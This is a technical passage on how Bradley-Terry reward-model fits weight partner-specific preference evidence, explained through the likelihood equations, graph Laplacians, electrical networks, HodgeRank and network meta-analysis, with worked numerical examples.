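The fitted score of response i is therefore a weighted average of m(i,j) + r(j) over its partners j. Each of these values is the score for i that would make the fit match its comparisons with j exactly. If j has a score of 1 and i beats it with log-odds of 2, partner j implies a score of 3 for i. Under Bradley-Terry, every partner implies the same score, so the weights have no effect. When labels depend on the partner, the implied scores differ and the fitted score depends on how they are weighted.

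The weight on partner j is q(i,j) times w(i,j). The developer controls q(i,j) by choosing which pairs to label, and w(i,j) comes from the shape of the sigmoid. A partner that is never compared with i has no direct weight, but it can still affect i's score by shifting the scores of partners that are compared with i.

This identity is exact, but the average is implicit. We can't use it to calculate r(i) directly from the data, because r(i) and r(j) also appear on the right-hand side, both on their own and inside the slopes. Newman notes that the likelihood equations have no closed-form solution in general. The usual method rearranges them into a formula for each player's strength, exp(r(i)), in terms of all the current strengths, and applies it repeatedly until the values stop changing. Newman found another rearrangement that reaches the same answer over a hundred times faster in some cases.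 The weighted average is also a rearrangement of these equations, useful mainly for interpreting the answer.

### Why near-certain labels count for less

If the fit roughly matches a pair's win rate p, the slope is close to p(1 − p). That is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair, 0.16 when one side wins 80% of the time, 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. Each comparison with a partner that i beats 99% of the time therefore has about a twenty-fifth of the weight of a comparison with a partner that i beats half the time.

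This happens because large differences in log-odds become small differences in probability near 0 and 1. Suppose that i beats j 99.9% of the time and the fit predicts 99%. The fitted log-odds are too low by 2.3, but the predicted probability is off by only 0.9 percentage points. If i instead beats j 91% of the time and the fit predicts 50%, the log-odds are again too low by 2.3, but the probability is off by 41 points. The likelihood equations add up errors in probability, so the second error counts about 45 times as much.

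These weights have a good statistical justification if Bradley-Terry is true. All partners then imply the same score for i, and the most precise way to combine noisy estimates of one number is to weight each by the inverse of its variance. An estimate of a pair's log-odds from n labels has a variance of about 1 / (n p (1 − p)), so it is imprecise when p is near 0 or 1. Taking the inverse and replacing n with q(i,j) gives the weights above. But the weights stay much the same when the partners imply different scores. The largest weights then go to the partners whose comparisons are most precise, and a developer may have no reason to care most about those partners.

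The slope also depends on how far the fit is from the truth. For a pair that i wins 99% of the time, the slope is 0.01 if the fit also predicts 99%, but 0.11 if it predicts an even match. So a pair with near-certain labels counts for more when the rest of the data pulls the fit away from it. In real data, the gaps between labels and fitted scores follow patterns. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes, when two versions of the same model meet, the votes are 1.37 times as decisive as the fitted scores imply.

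### Solving the example

The example can be solved by hand because it is symmetric. W faces A and B equally often, so by the equation for W, the two fitted probabilities of beating W must add up to the true total, 0.90 + 0.80 = 1.70. They are therefore 0.85 + u for A and 0.85 − u for B, for some u. Similarly, the fitted probabilities of beating S must add up to 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.75, so they are 0.375 + v for A and 0.375 − v for B, for some v.

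With 80% weak partners, the equation for A becomes

0.8 × (0.05 − u) = 0.2 × (0.075 + v).

The left side is the number of A's wins against W, per comparison, that the fit fails to predict, and the right side is the number it wrongly predicts against S. B's equation is the same, so finding both u and v takes one more condition. The fit has only one gap r(A) − r(B), so A's log-odds must exceed B's by the same amount against both partners. Solving by trial and error gives u = 0.021, v = 0.039 and a gap of 0.34.

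If r(W) is set to 0, the fitted scores are 1.91 for A, 1.58 for B and 2.26 for S. The next table shows how each pair contributes to the average.

| Pair | Share q | True probability | Fitted probability | True log-odds m | Fitted gap d | Slope w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and W | 0.40 | 0.900 | 0.871 | 2.20 | 1.91 | 0.101 |
| A and S | 0.10 | 0.300 | 0.414 | −0.85 | −0.35 | 0.228 |
| B and W | 0.40 | 0.800 | 0.829 | 1.39 | 1.58 | 0.151 |
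| B and S | 0.10 | 0.450 | 0.336 | −0.20 | −0.68 | 0.237 |

For A, partner W implies a score of 2.20 + 0 = 2.20, and partner S implies −0.85 + 2.26 = 1.41. The two scores have weights of 0.40 × 0.101 = 0.040 and 0.10 × 0.228 = 0.023, or 64% and 36% of the total. The weighted average is 1.91, as it should be. For B, the implied scores are 1.39 and 2.06, the weights are 72% and 28%, and the weighted average is 1.58.

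A and B put different weights on the same partner, so subtracting one average from the other does not directly give an average of partner-specific effects. The equations for the partners fix this. Let e(k) be the amount by which A's true probability of beating partner k exceeds the fitted one. It is 0.029 for W and −0.114 for S. Because the fitted probabilities for A and B have the right total, B's error against k must be −e(k). By the definition of the slope, A's true log-odds against k exceed the fitted gap by e(k) / w(A,k), and B's fall short of it by e(k) / w(B,k). Subtracting B's log-odds from A's gives

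effect with partner k − [r(A) − r(B)] = e(k) × [1/w(A,k) + 1/w(B,k)].

Now define h(k) = 1 / [1/w(A,k) + 1/w(B,k)], and let f(k) be the share of comparisons that involve partner k. Then e(k) is h(k) times the left-hand side, and A's likelihood equation says that the sum of f(k) e(k) over the partners is zero. So

r(A) − r(B) = sum over k of f(k) h(k) [m(A,k) − m(B,k)] / sum over k of f(k) h(k).

When each partner is compared only with A and B, and equally often with each, the fitted gap is a weighted average of the partner-specific effects, with all weights positive. Because h(k) is always smaller than either of the two slopes, a partner gets a low weight if it almost always beats, or almost always loses to, even one of the two responses.

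With 80% weak partners, h is 0.060 for W and 0.116 for S. The weights are 0.8 × 0.060 = 0.048 for W and 0.2 × 0.116 = 0.023 for S, so W has about 68% of the total weight. This is less than its 80% share of the comparisons because A and B both beat it so often. The gap is 0.68 × 0.81 − 0.32 × 0.65, or about +0.34.

The point at which the order flips is easier to find. If A and B have equal scores, u and v are both zero, and A's equation reduces to

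f(W) × 0.05 = (1 − f(W)) × 0.075,

which gives f(W) = 0.6 exactly. A wins 10 percentage points more often than B against W and 15 points less often against S, and these differences cancel when W appears one and a half times as often as S. At that mix, both responses win 66% of their comparisons. They face the same mix of partners, and the fit has to reproduce each one's overall win rate, so whichever wins more often overall must get the higher score.

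| Comparisons with W | A's win rate | B's win rate | Fitted gap | Weight on W | Plain average of the effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.78 | 0.73 | +0.34 | 0.68 | +0.52 |
| 60% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.44 | +0.23 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.625 | −0.14 | 0.35 | +0.08 |
| 20% | 0.42 | 0.52 | −0.47 | 0.12 | −0.36 |

The last column weights the two effects only by how often each partner appears. It changes sign when about 44% of the comparisons involve W, whereas the fitted gap changes sign at 60%. Between those two shares, A is ahead of B on the average partner-specific effect, but the fit ranks B first. Even a developer who knows the mix of partners therefore cannot read the fitted gap as the average effect over that mix.

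The slopes change with the mix of partners, even though the labels for each pair stay the same. For A and W, the slope rises from 0.101 with 80% weak partners to 0.117 with 20%, because the fit then predicts that A beats W only 82% of the time. The slope changes are small in this example, and most of the change in the weights comes from the partner shares.

### The closest Bradley-Terry model

There is a second way to describe the same scores. The KL divergence from a pair's true win probability p to a fitted probability s is

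p log(p / s) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − s)).

A pair's KL divergence is zero when s equals p and positive otherwise. It equals the pair's negative average log-likelihood plus a term that depends only on p, which the scores do not affect. Maximising the likelihood therefore minimises the average KL divergence, with each pair weighted in proportion to q(i,j). This is why the fit returns the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true preferences, as Pukdee and colleagues proved.

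This result is a case of a general theorem about fitting a model that is wrong. The Stanford lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) give a short derivation. By the law of large numbers, the average log-likelihood converges to its expected value, so the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to the parameters whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the truth, if there is a unique minimum. The notes call this the KL projection of the truth onto the model. Halbert White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (*Econometrica*, 1982) is the standard reference for the technical conditions.

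The two descriptions agree closely. When the fit is nearly right about a pair, the KL divergence is about half of p(1 − p) times the squared error in log-odds. Minimising it is then almost the same as a least-squares fit to the log-odds with weights q(i,j) p(i,j) (1 − p(i,j)). That fit produces weighted averages, with nearly the same weights as the formula for r(i). The slopes w(i,j) make the formula exact even when the errors are large.

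"Closest" refers to the probabilities as a whole, so a model can be close while putting two responses in the wrong order for one of the partners. With 80% weak partners, the smallest average loss any predictor could achieve in the example is 0.460 per comparison, and the Bradley-Terry fit has a loss of 0.468. A developer would hardly notice a difference of 0.008 on held-out data, especially without knowing the smallest achievable loss, but the fit still ranks A above B even though B does much better against S. This misfit, about 0.012 bits per comparison, is still roughly twelve times what Xing found between models in the Arena votes.

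More labels do not reduce this kind of error. They bring the estimated gap closer to +0.34, while the effects with the two partners stay at +0.81 and −0.65. Standard errors describe only the uncertainty about the projection, and the usual formula is unreliable even for that because it assumes the model is correct. The Stanford notes derive the sandwich estimator, which doesn't need this assumption. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the voting site, used it for the confidence intervals on its leaderboard.

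The same paper defines its scores as those that minimise the expected loss under a stated distribution of pairs, uniform by default. The site deliberately showed visitors more pairs of similar strength, so the fit weighted each vote by the inverse of the probability of drawing its pair. This makes q(i,j) equal for all pairs. The slopes still enter the weighted average, so lopsided pairs count for less than even ones.

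Pukdee and colleagues checked the projection result on synthetic data, where they knew the right answer. They drew 16 random vectors to use as both prompts and responses, and used a small neural network to give each prompt-response pair a true score between −1 and 1. They generated one set of labels that followed Bradley-Terry with these scores and another that did not.

To build the second set, they picked three responses a, b and c and moved a little probability towards a beating b, b beating c and c beating a. Each response gains as many expected wins in one pairing as it loses in the other, so its overall win rate, its likelihood equation and the fitted scores stay the same. They repeated this for up to 20 triples per prompt. No scores can reproduce the resulting preferences, but the closest Bradley-Terry model has the original scores.

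They trained a network on each set and measured the root-mean-square error in the scores and the average error in the predicted win probabilities.

| Training comparisons | Score error, Bradley-Terry labels | Score error, other labels | Probability error, Bradley-Terry labels | Probability error, other labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 8,192 | 0.152 | 0.150 | 0.043 | 0.081 |
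| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

The scores approached the same target whether or not the labels followed Bradley-Terry. The final score error was somewhat lower for the labels that did not, although the two errors were almost equal at 8,192 comparisons. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points with Bradley-Terry labels but was still 6.6 points with the others, and most of those 6.6 points were error that no set of scores could remove.

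This way of building the labels is fairly general, because the errors of any Bradley-Terry fit have the same form. In the example with 80% weak partners, the fit underestimates how often A beats W, W beats B, B beats S and S beats A. Each underestimate, multiplied by the pair's share of comparisons, is 0.0114. These errors form a loop of four even though the preferences contain no cycle. They balance because the likelihood equations require each response's weighted surpluses and shortfalls of wins to cancel.

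In their check, Pukdee and colleagues kept the frequency of every pair the same in both sets of labels, and chose changes to the win probabilities that cancelled at those frequencies. If they had kept the altered win probabilities but collected twice as many comparisons of a with b, the gains and losses for a and b would generally not have cancelled, and the fitted scores would have differed from the original ones.

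## How the comparison graph sets the weights

In the example with a weak and a strong partner, labellers compared W and S only with A and B, so each partner contributed one partner-specific effect to the fitted gap. Most sets of repeated comparisons are more complicated, because labellers may also compare A with B, or W with S. A response that is never compared with A can still affect A's score through a response that is. The weights then depend on the whole comparison graph, whose nodes are responses and whose edges are the pairs that labellers compare.

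### The equations in matrix form

Let c(i,j) = q(i,j) w(i,j), the pair's share of the comparisons times its slope. The likelihood equation for response i can then be written as

sum over j of c(i,j) [r(i) − r(j)] = sum over j of c(i,j) m(i,j).

There is one such equation for each response. Together they are

L r = b,

where r is the list of scores and b(i) is the right-hand side for response i. The matrix L is the *weighted graph Laplacian*. Its diagonal entry for i is the sum of c(i,j) over all of i's partners, and its entry for i and j is −c(i,j), or zero if labellers never compare them. With three responses, the first row says

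[c(A,B) + c(A,C)] r(A) − c(A,B) r(B) − c(A,C) r(C) = c(A,B) m(A,B) + c(A,C) m(A,C).

Every row of L sums to zero, so adding the same number to all the scores changes nothing.

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) derives the same equation for the simpler problem of choosing scores that minimise the sum of c(i,j) [m(i,j) − (r(i) − r(j))]² over all compared pairs. The weights c(i,j) are fixed in advance there, so the scores follow from one set of linear equations. In a Bradley-Terry fit, the slopes inside c(i,j) depend on the scores. But the fitted scores are exactly those that weighted least squares would give with the slopes from the fit, so results about least squares on graphs also apply to Bradley-Terry fits.

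### Weights as electric current

Think of each compared pair as a resistor joining two responses, with conductance c(i,j). Conductance is the inverse of resistance, so a pair with many comparisons carries current easily. Attach a battery so that one unit of current enters the network at i and leaves at j, and let I(k,l) be the current that flows from k to l. Then

r(i) − r(j) = sum over compared pairs of I(k,l) m(k,l).

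The proof uses the voltages v at the responses. The current from k to l is c(k,l) [v(k) − v(l)], and the net current out of each response is the corresponding entry of L v. So L v is 1 at i, −1 at j and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying each entry of L v by the response's score and adding up therefore gives r(i) − r(j). Because L is symmetric, multiplying each entry of L r by the response's voltage and adding up gives the same total. Since L r = b, that total is the sum of v(k) b(k), which equals the sum over pairs of c(k,l) [v(k) − v(l)] m(k,l), as in the formula above.

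*Network meta‐analysis and random walks* (Davies, Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 2022) proves the equivalent result for combining medical trials and also explains it with a random walk. The walk starts at i and moves between responses that were compared, choosing each move with probability proportional to its conductance, until it reaches j. The current from k to l is the average number of moves from k to l minus the average number from l to k.

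Current flows from i to j along every available path, so the fitted gap is a weighted average of the paths' estimates. Each path's estimate is the sum of the log-odds along it, and its weight is the fraction of the current that flows along it. The weights are never negative and add up to one.

For a direct comparison, the estimate is m(i,j) and the conductance is c(i,j). For a path through a partner k that labellers compare only with i and j, the estimate is m(i,k) + m(k,j). This is the partner-specific effect m(i,k) − m(j,k). The resistances along a path add up, so its conductance is

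1 / [1/c(i,k) + 1/c(j,k)] = c(i,k) c(j,k) / [c(i,k) + c(j,k)],

and its weight is proportional to this. In the earlier example with 80% weak partners, the formula gives 0.0242 for the path through W and 0.0116 for the path through S. W therefore has 68% of the weight, as before.

The new formula also covers partners that are compared with one response much more often than the other. Suppose c(i,k) is 0.10 and c(j,k) is 0.01. The path's conductance is then 0.0091, slightly less than the smaller value. Doubling c(i,k) raises it by only 5%, but doubling c(j,k) raises it by 83%. A partner compared with i thousands of times and with j a handful of times therefore provides little information about the gap between i and j.

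Longer paths appear once labellers compare the partners with each other. Take four responses, A, B, C and D, and suppose that every pair has the same conductance except A and D, which labellers never compare. Let the resistance of each pair be 1. Current from A to B can go directly or through C. From C it can go straight to B, with a resistance of 1, or through D, with a resistance of 2. These two routes together have a resistance of 2/3, so the whole route through C has a resistance of 5/3. The current therefore splits as follows:

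| Path | Estimate of r(A) − r(B) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | m(A,B) | 5/8 |
| A to C to B | m(A,C) + m(C,B) | 1/4 |
| A to C to D to B | m(A,C) + m(C,D) + m(D,B) | 1/8 |

The last estimate equals the effect of A over D when each is compared with C, plus the direct advantage of D over B, so it is not the effect of A over B with any single partner. So in a general comparison graph, the fitted gap between two responses also depends on partner dependence in comparisons between other responses, including some that are never compared with one of the two.

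Larger graphs can have more paths than pairs. The current through each pair is still unique, but there are many ways to divide it among paths. Davies and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm gave different answers depending on the order in which it picked the paths. The choice of division does not affect the fitted gap.

### Spanning trees

A *spanning tree* is a set of compared pairs that links all the responses without forming a loop. If labellers compared only those pairs, there would be only one path between any two responses, and the scores would match the log-odds of every compared pair exactly. Each spanning tree of a comparison graph therefore gives a complete set of scores.

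*The (logarithmic) least squares optimality of the arithmetic (geometric) mean* (Bozóki and Tsyganok, 2017) proves that when all pairs have equal weight, the least-squares scores are the plain average of the scores from all spanning trees. One of its examples is the four-response graph above, which has eight spanning trees. Five contain the direct comparison of A and B, two link A to B through C alone, and one links them through C and D. Dividing these counts by eight gives the weights 5/8, 1/4 and 1/8.

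Bozóki and Tsyganok leave unequal weights as an extension, but their argument still works if a pair with conductance 3 is replaced by three parallel pairs with conductance 1. A tree that includes the pair can use any of the three copies, so it counts three times. In general, each tree's weight is the product of the conductances of its pairs. The number of trees grows very quickly (ten responses with every pair compared have 100 million), so trees are more useful for proving things about the fit than for computing it.

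### Why the choice of pairs changes the scores

Hamilton and colleagues' proofs about Elo ratings show how the choice of pairs affects the scores. The proofs assume that the win probabilities and the probability of each pairing are fixed.

A solution exists whenever the comparison graph is connected. On average, Elo updates move very distant ratings closer together, so the expected update maps a large enough ball of ratings into itself. This map is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it has at least one fixed point, which solves the likelihood equations.

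Hamilton and colleagues prove geometrically that there is only one solution, but a simpler argument also works. Suppose two sets of scores, r and r', both solve the equations, and let i be the response for which r(i) − r'(i) is largest. Every gap r(i) − r(j) is at least as large as r'(i) − r'(j), so i's predicted win rate against each partner is at least as high under r as under r'. But both sets of scores must give i the same overall win rate, so the predictions must be equal for every partner. Each partner's score therefore differs between r and r' by the same amount as i's. The same argument applies to the partners' partners, and so on through a connected graph, so the two sets of scores can differ only by a constant. If the graph is in two disconnected pieces, the argument applies only within each piece, and nothing determines the gap between them.

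Hamilton and colleagues' key theorem is that if the log-odds are not differences of scores, at least two schedules give different ratings. The proof first finds two players joined by two paths along which the log-odds add up to different totals. Such players must exist, because if every path between any two players gave the same total, those totals would define scores that reproduce all the log-odds. Each path can be extended to a spanning tree. A schedule that uses only the pairs in one of these trees makes the rating gap between the two players equal to the total along that tree's path, so the two trees give different ratings.

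The proof uses extreme schedules that leave out most pairs, but the result does not depend on them. The ratings change continuously with the schedule, so moving gradually from one tree to the other produces every rating gap between the two extremes. Any departure from Bradley-Terry, however small, therefore makes the scores depend on the choice of pairs. The theorem does not give the size of this effect for realistic schedules, and a small departure can move the scores only a little.

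Hamilton and colleagues also think this explains why Elo ratings can fail to settle when a system uses current ratings to choose opponents. Each change in the ratings changes who plays whom, which changes the values the ratings move towards. A developer who uses current reward scores to decide which pairs to label next could face the same problem.

### A three-response cycle

Suppose that A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 70% of the time. The log-odds for the winner of each pair are 0.847. A's log-odds against C are therefore −0.847 on the direct path and 0.847 + 0.847 ≈ 1.69 on the path through B.

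If labellers compare all three pairs equally often, the fit gives all three responses the same score. The path through B has twice the resistance of the direct path, so it gets one third of the weight and the direct path gets two thirds. The weighted values, 1.69 × 1/3 and −0.85 × 2/3, cancel exactly before rounding.

Now suppose that A, B and C come from successive versions of a model, with A the newest, and that the developer compares each version only with the one before. Labellers never compare A with C, so the fit links them only through B and puts A 1.69 above C. It predicts that A would beat C 84% of the time, but A would actually win 30%. The fit is perfect on every pair in the dataset, so no amount of held-out data from the same pairs would reveal the mistake.

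Adding some comparisons of A with C helps only gradually. If labellers compare A with C a quarter as often as each of the other pairs, symmetry puts B halfway between A and C. With x as the gap between neighbours, the equation for A is

4 [0.70 − σ(x)] + [0.30 − σ(2x)] = 0,

which gives x = 0.41 and a gap of 0.82 between A and C. The table also shows what happens when the pair is more common than the others.

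| Comparisons of A with C, relative to each other pair | Weight on the direct path | r(A) − r(C) | Predicted chance that A beats C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.69 | 84% | A, B, C |
| A quarter as many | 34% | 0.82 | 69% | A, B, C |
| Equally many | 67% | 0 | 50% | All equal |
| Four times as many | 88% | −0.55 | 37% | C, B, A |

The true win probabilities are the same in every row, but the fitted order in the last row is the reverse of that in the first two. In the second row, a dataset with 9,000 labels would have 1,000 comparing A and C, and about 700 of those would favour C. The fit would still predict that A wins 69% of the time. The usual formula would give the fitted gap of 0.82 between A and C a standard error of about 0.04, so the reported uncertainty would not indicate a problem.

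A cycle makes the effect easy to see because no order is right for all three pairs. But the order can also reverse without a cycle, as in the earlier example with W and S.

### The score part and the cyclic part

Jiang and colleagues' method, now known as HodgeRank, describes exactly what a fit keeps and what it discards. It splits the log-odds of every compared pair into two parts:

m(i,j) = [r(i) − r(j)] + e(i,j).

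The first is the *score part*. The second is the *cyclic part*, which satisfies

sum over j of c(i,j) e(i,j) = 0 for every response i.

If we treat c(i,j) e(i,j) as a flow from i to j, the flow into each response equals the flow out of it, so the flow must consist of loops. In the earlier example, the errors of 0.0114 formed one such loop through A, W, B and S.

The two parts are orthogonal, meaning that their pairwise products, weighted by c(i,j), sum to zero. The weighted sum of squared log-odds therefore splits into a share that the scores explain and a share that they do not. Jiang and colleagues use the size of the cyclic part as a "certificate of reliability" for a ranking. If it is small, one score per item describes the data well.

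Jiang and colleagues also separate loops of three from longer loops. Suppose that people consistently prefer caviar, foie gras and truffles to hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, but their preferences form cycles within each group. Most of the inconsistency is then in small loops among similar items, and they suggest trusting the ranking between the groups but not within them. A developer who uses a reward model to choose among several strong responses would then be relying on the less trustworthy part of the ranking. The loop through A, W, B and S, however, contains no triangle of compared pairs, so an analyst who looked only at triples would find no inconsistency there.

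The split between the score and cyclic parts depends on the weights as well as the labellers' preferences. If labellers compare every pair equally often, the log-odds in the 70% cycle are entirely cyclic. If they compare A with C a quarter as often as the other pairs, the same log-odds have a score part that ranks A first, B second and C third. If they never compare A with C, the cyclic part disappears. The number of independent loops in a connected graph is the number of compared pairs, minus the number of responses, plus one. A tree has no loops, so Bradley-Terry fits its data perfectly, whatever labellers would have said about the missing pairs.

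The least-squares solution is especially simple when labellers compare every pair and all the weights are equal. With n responses whose scores sum to zero, the equation for i reduces to

r(i) = (1/n) × sum over k of m(i,k),

which is the mean of row i in the table of log-odds, including m(i,i) = 0. Jiang and colleagues identify this row mean with the Borda count, although here it averages log-odds rather than win rates. Subtracting the same formula for j gives

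r(i) − r(j) = (1/n) × sum over k of [m(i,k) − m(j,k)].

In this case, the gap is the plain average of the partner-specific effects over all n responses. The direct comparison appears twice, once for k = i and once for k = j, so it has a weight of 2/n. Each other partner has a weight of 1/n.

Comparing every pair equally often does not guarantee that Bradley-Terry recovers this average, because it makes q(i,j) equal but not the slopes. In the earlier case, A beats B and B beats C with log-odds of 1, and A beats C with log-odds of 3. The row means put A 1.33 above B. The Bradley-Terry fit to equal numbers of comparisons puts A only 1.19 above B, because the lopsided pair A and C gets less weight. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) makes the general point that a balanced design recovers the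 score part from numerical ratings of each pair's difference, but is not guaranteed to do so from win-or-lose labels.

In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) avoid the slopes by first estimating the win probability of every pair, then converting these probabilities to log-odds and applying the equal-weight formula. This gives the usual scores if Bradley-Terry holds. If it does not, the result no longer depends on how often each pair appeared, but it does depend on having a good estimate for every pair, including rare ones. A response that wins nearly all its comparisons with some partner is also a problem, because small errors in a probability near 1 become large errors in log-odds.

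### When indirect evidence outweighs direct evidence

The direct comparison has a weight of 2/n, which is one half with four responses and only one fifth with ten. Suppose i beats j 70% of the time in a balanced set of ten. The least-squares scores still rank j above i if the effects of i over j with the other eight partners average less than −0.21.

If Bradley-Terry holds, every path between i and j estimates the same reward gap, so ignoring the indirect paths would waste most of the data. If labels depend on the comparison partner, the paths estimate different quantities, and only the direct path measures which one labellers prefer when they see i and j together.

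Medical statisticians face the same problem in *network meta-analysis*, which combines trials of several treatments, including treatments that no trial has compared directly. For example, Davies and colleagues analyse 26 trials of 11 psychological treatments for depression, which directly compare only 20 of the 55 possible pairs. Rücker (2012) applied the electrical method to this field, using the variances of the trial results as resistances. More precise trials therefore carry more current, and the variance of each combined estimate is the effective resistance between the two treatments. Similarly, the weights c(i,j) in a Bradley-Terry fit are close to the inverse variances of the estimated log-odds.

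Suppose that a small trial compares treatments A and C and finds a log odds ratio for recovery of −0.5, with a variance of 0.16. Two large trials compare A with B and B with C. They find +0.3 and +0.2, each with a variance of 0.02. The indirect estimate for A over C is +0.5, with a variance of 0.04. Weighting by inverse variance gives the direct estimate 20% of the weight and the indirect one 80%, so the combined estimate is

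0.2 × (−0.5) + 0.8 × 0.5 = +0.3.

The analysis favours A over C, although the only trial that compared them favoured C. The combined estimate's standard error of 0.18 does not account for this disagreement. The two estimates differ by 1.0, with a standard error of 0.45, so chance does not explain the difference very well.

Statisticians call such a disagreement *inconsistency* or *incoherence*. In the Cochrane handbook, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, consistency is the statistical counterpart of transitivity, the core assumption behind any indirect comparison. Transitivity here means that the trials are similar enough for the effects of A over B and B over C to add up to the effect of A over C, not that preferences are free of cycles. If the trials of A against B enrolled mostly young patients and the trials of B against C mostly old ones, the sum may not describe either group.

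The precedent from medicine is less reassuring for preference labels. A patient who takes A is unaffected by whether the other arm of the trial takes B or C, so each treatment has its own recovery rate within any one population, and the effects have to add up. Inconsistency must therefore come from chance, bias or differences between the trials, and an analyst can look for its source. A labeller, however, sees both responses at once, so the log-odds may fail to add up even if the same people judge every pair under the same conditions. Collecting cleaner labels would not necessarily remove the inconsistency.

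Medical reviewers use software called CINeMA to calculate how much each direct comparison contributes to each combined estimate, so they can see how much a result depends on trials with a high risk of bias. A developer with repeated labels could run the same calculation on a Bradley-Terry fit. For two responses that the reward model must choose between, it would show how much of the fitted gap comes from comparing them with each other and how much comes from comparisons with partners that neither will face in deployment.

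## How the distribution of partners sets the scores

Developers usually sample responses and pair them up rather than choosing each pair individually. The comparison graph therefore follows from a partner distribution, which gives the probability that each response serves as a partner. If every response faces the same partner distribution, we can find the order of the scores with a simple rule instead of tracing currents through a network.

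### When all responses face the same partners

Suppose that a developer builds each comparison by drawing two responses independently from the same distribution μ. The share of comparisons between i and j is then proportional to μ(i) μ(j). Dividing the likelihood equation for i by μ(i) leaves

sum over j of μ(j) p(i,j) = sum over j of μ(j) σ(r(i) − r(j)).

(Both sums include j = i, which adds μ(i)/2 to each side.) The left side is i's average win rate over μ, or its Borda score, after a voting rule that gives candidates points for each rival they beat. Call it B(i). The right side is G(r(i)), where

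G(s) = sum over j of μ(j) σ(s − r(j)).

G is the same function for every response, and it increases with s because σ does. Since B(i) = G(r(i)) for every i, r(i) is greater than r(j) exactly when B(i) is greater than B(j). With unlimited labels, the fit therefore ranks responses by average win rate.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this for uniformly drawn pairs. Its version also penalises large scores to keep them finite, which adds a multiple of r(i) to the right-hand side. That term also rises with the score, so the order stays the same. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) states the result for any sampling distribution and for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs without a separate reward model.

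The rule explains why the fit gets the order wrong in Xing's example of three proofs, where A is the best and usually beats both B and C. If the three are equally common, A's average win rate is 57% and B's is 59%, because B beats C so often. In general, A's average win rate exceeds B's by

0.099 × [μ(A) + μ(B)] − 0.282 × μ(C).

A therefore ranks first if C makes up less than 26% of the samples, and B ranks first if C makes up more. Training pairs from a model that rarely produces the flawed proof C would put A and B in the right order.

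Some kinds of partner dependence can't reverse the order in this way. If the labels satisfy strong stochastic transitivity and i ranks above j in the labellers' order, then i wins at least as often as j against every partner k. When k ranks below j or above i, this follows from the definition. When k ranks between them, i wins at least half the time and j at most half. So i's average win rate is at least as high as j's, whatever the partner distribution.

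In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove this for a related training objective that ranks responses by the same average win rates. They also show that, for any number of responses above two, there are labels whose pairwise majorities form a consistent order but violate strong stochastic transitivity, and for which some choice of μ puts the best response in any position except last. It cannot come last because it wins more than half the time against every other response, while the win rates in the pool average one half.

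If one response usually beats each of the others, there is always a choice of μ that gives it the highest score. For instance, a developer could draw that response as the partner almost every time. It would then win about half of its comparisons, because nearly all of them would be against copies of itself, and every other response would win less than half.

A shared partner distribution can therefore change the ranking only if the preferences violate strong stochastic transitivity. Chawla and colleagues measured such violations in seven language models. Milder partner dependence changes only the gaps between scores.

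### Pooled labellers

Siththaranjan and colleagues arrived at the Borda score while studying a different problem. They use *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the labeller is or which instructions they had. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to help high school students with college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The few low-income customers badly need that information. The pooled labels favour leaving it out, even though including it would do more good on average.

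If each labeller always picks the response they value more, a response's average win rate equals its percentile in the pool of partners, averaged over labellers. The strength of a labeller's preference for one response over another therefore affects win rates only through the number of partners the labeller ranks between the two. Adding more of these partners gives that labeller's opinion more weight, even if no labeller's preferences change.

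Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on synthetic data. Each option is a number a between 0 and 1, and its utility is a if a is below 0.8. Otherwise its utility is 2a or zero, depending on a coin toss that is not an input to the reward model. The average utility is a in both cases, so it rises over the whole range. But with partners drawn uniformly, the average win rate rises to 0.9 just below a = 0.8 and then drops to 0.45. The fitted scores closely followed the win rates.

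They also trained reward models on a public dataset in which labellers judged half of the pairs on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, the model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time, compared with 52% for the model trained only on the helpfulness labels and 4% for the one trained only on the harmlessness labels. As a remedy, they predict a distribution of scores for each response and use a low quantile of it, which penalises responses that labellers would disagree about. Their better version of this method cut the rate from 25% to 13%, while accuracy on the helpfulness labels fell from 68% to 66%.

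Shirali and colleagues show how sensitive the order can be to the pool. Suppose that two types of labeller are equally common, and each follows Bradley-Terry with these rewards:

| Response | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| y2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| y3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the pooled labels, y1 beats y2 49.8% of the time. Against y3, y1 wins 57.5% of the time and y2 wins 52.0%. If y1 and y2 are equally common in the pool, raising the share of y3 from 2% to 4% moves y1 from second place to first in the fitted scores, with the switch at about 3.7%.

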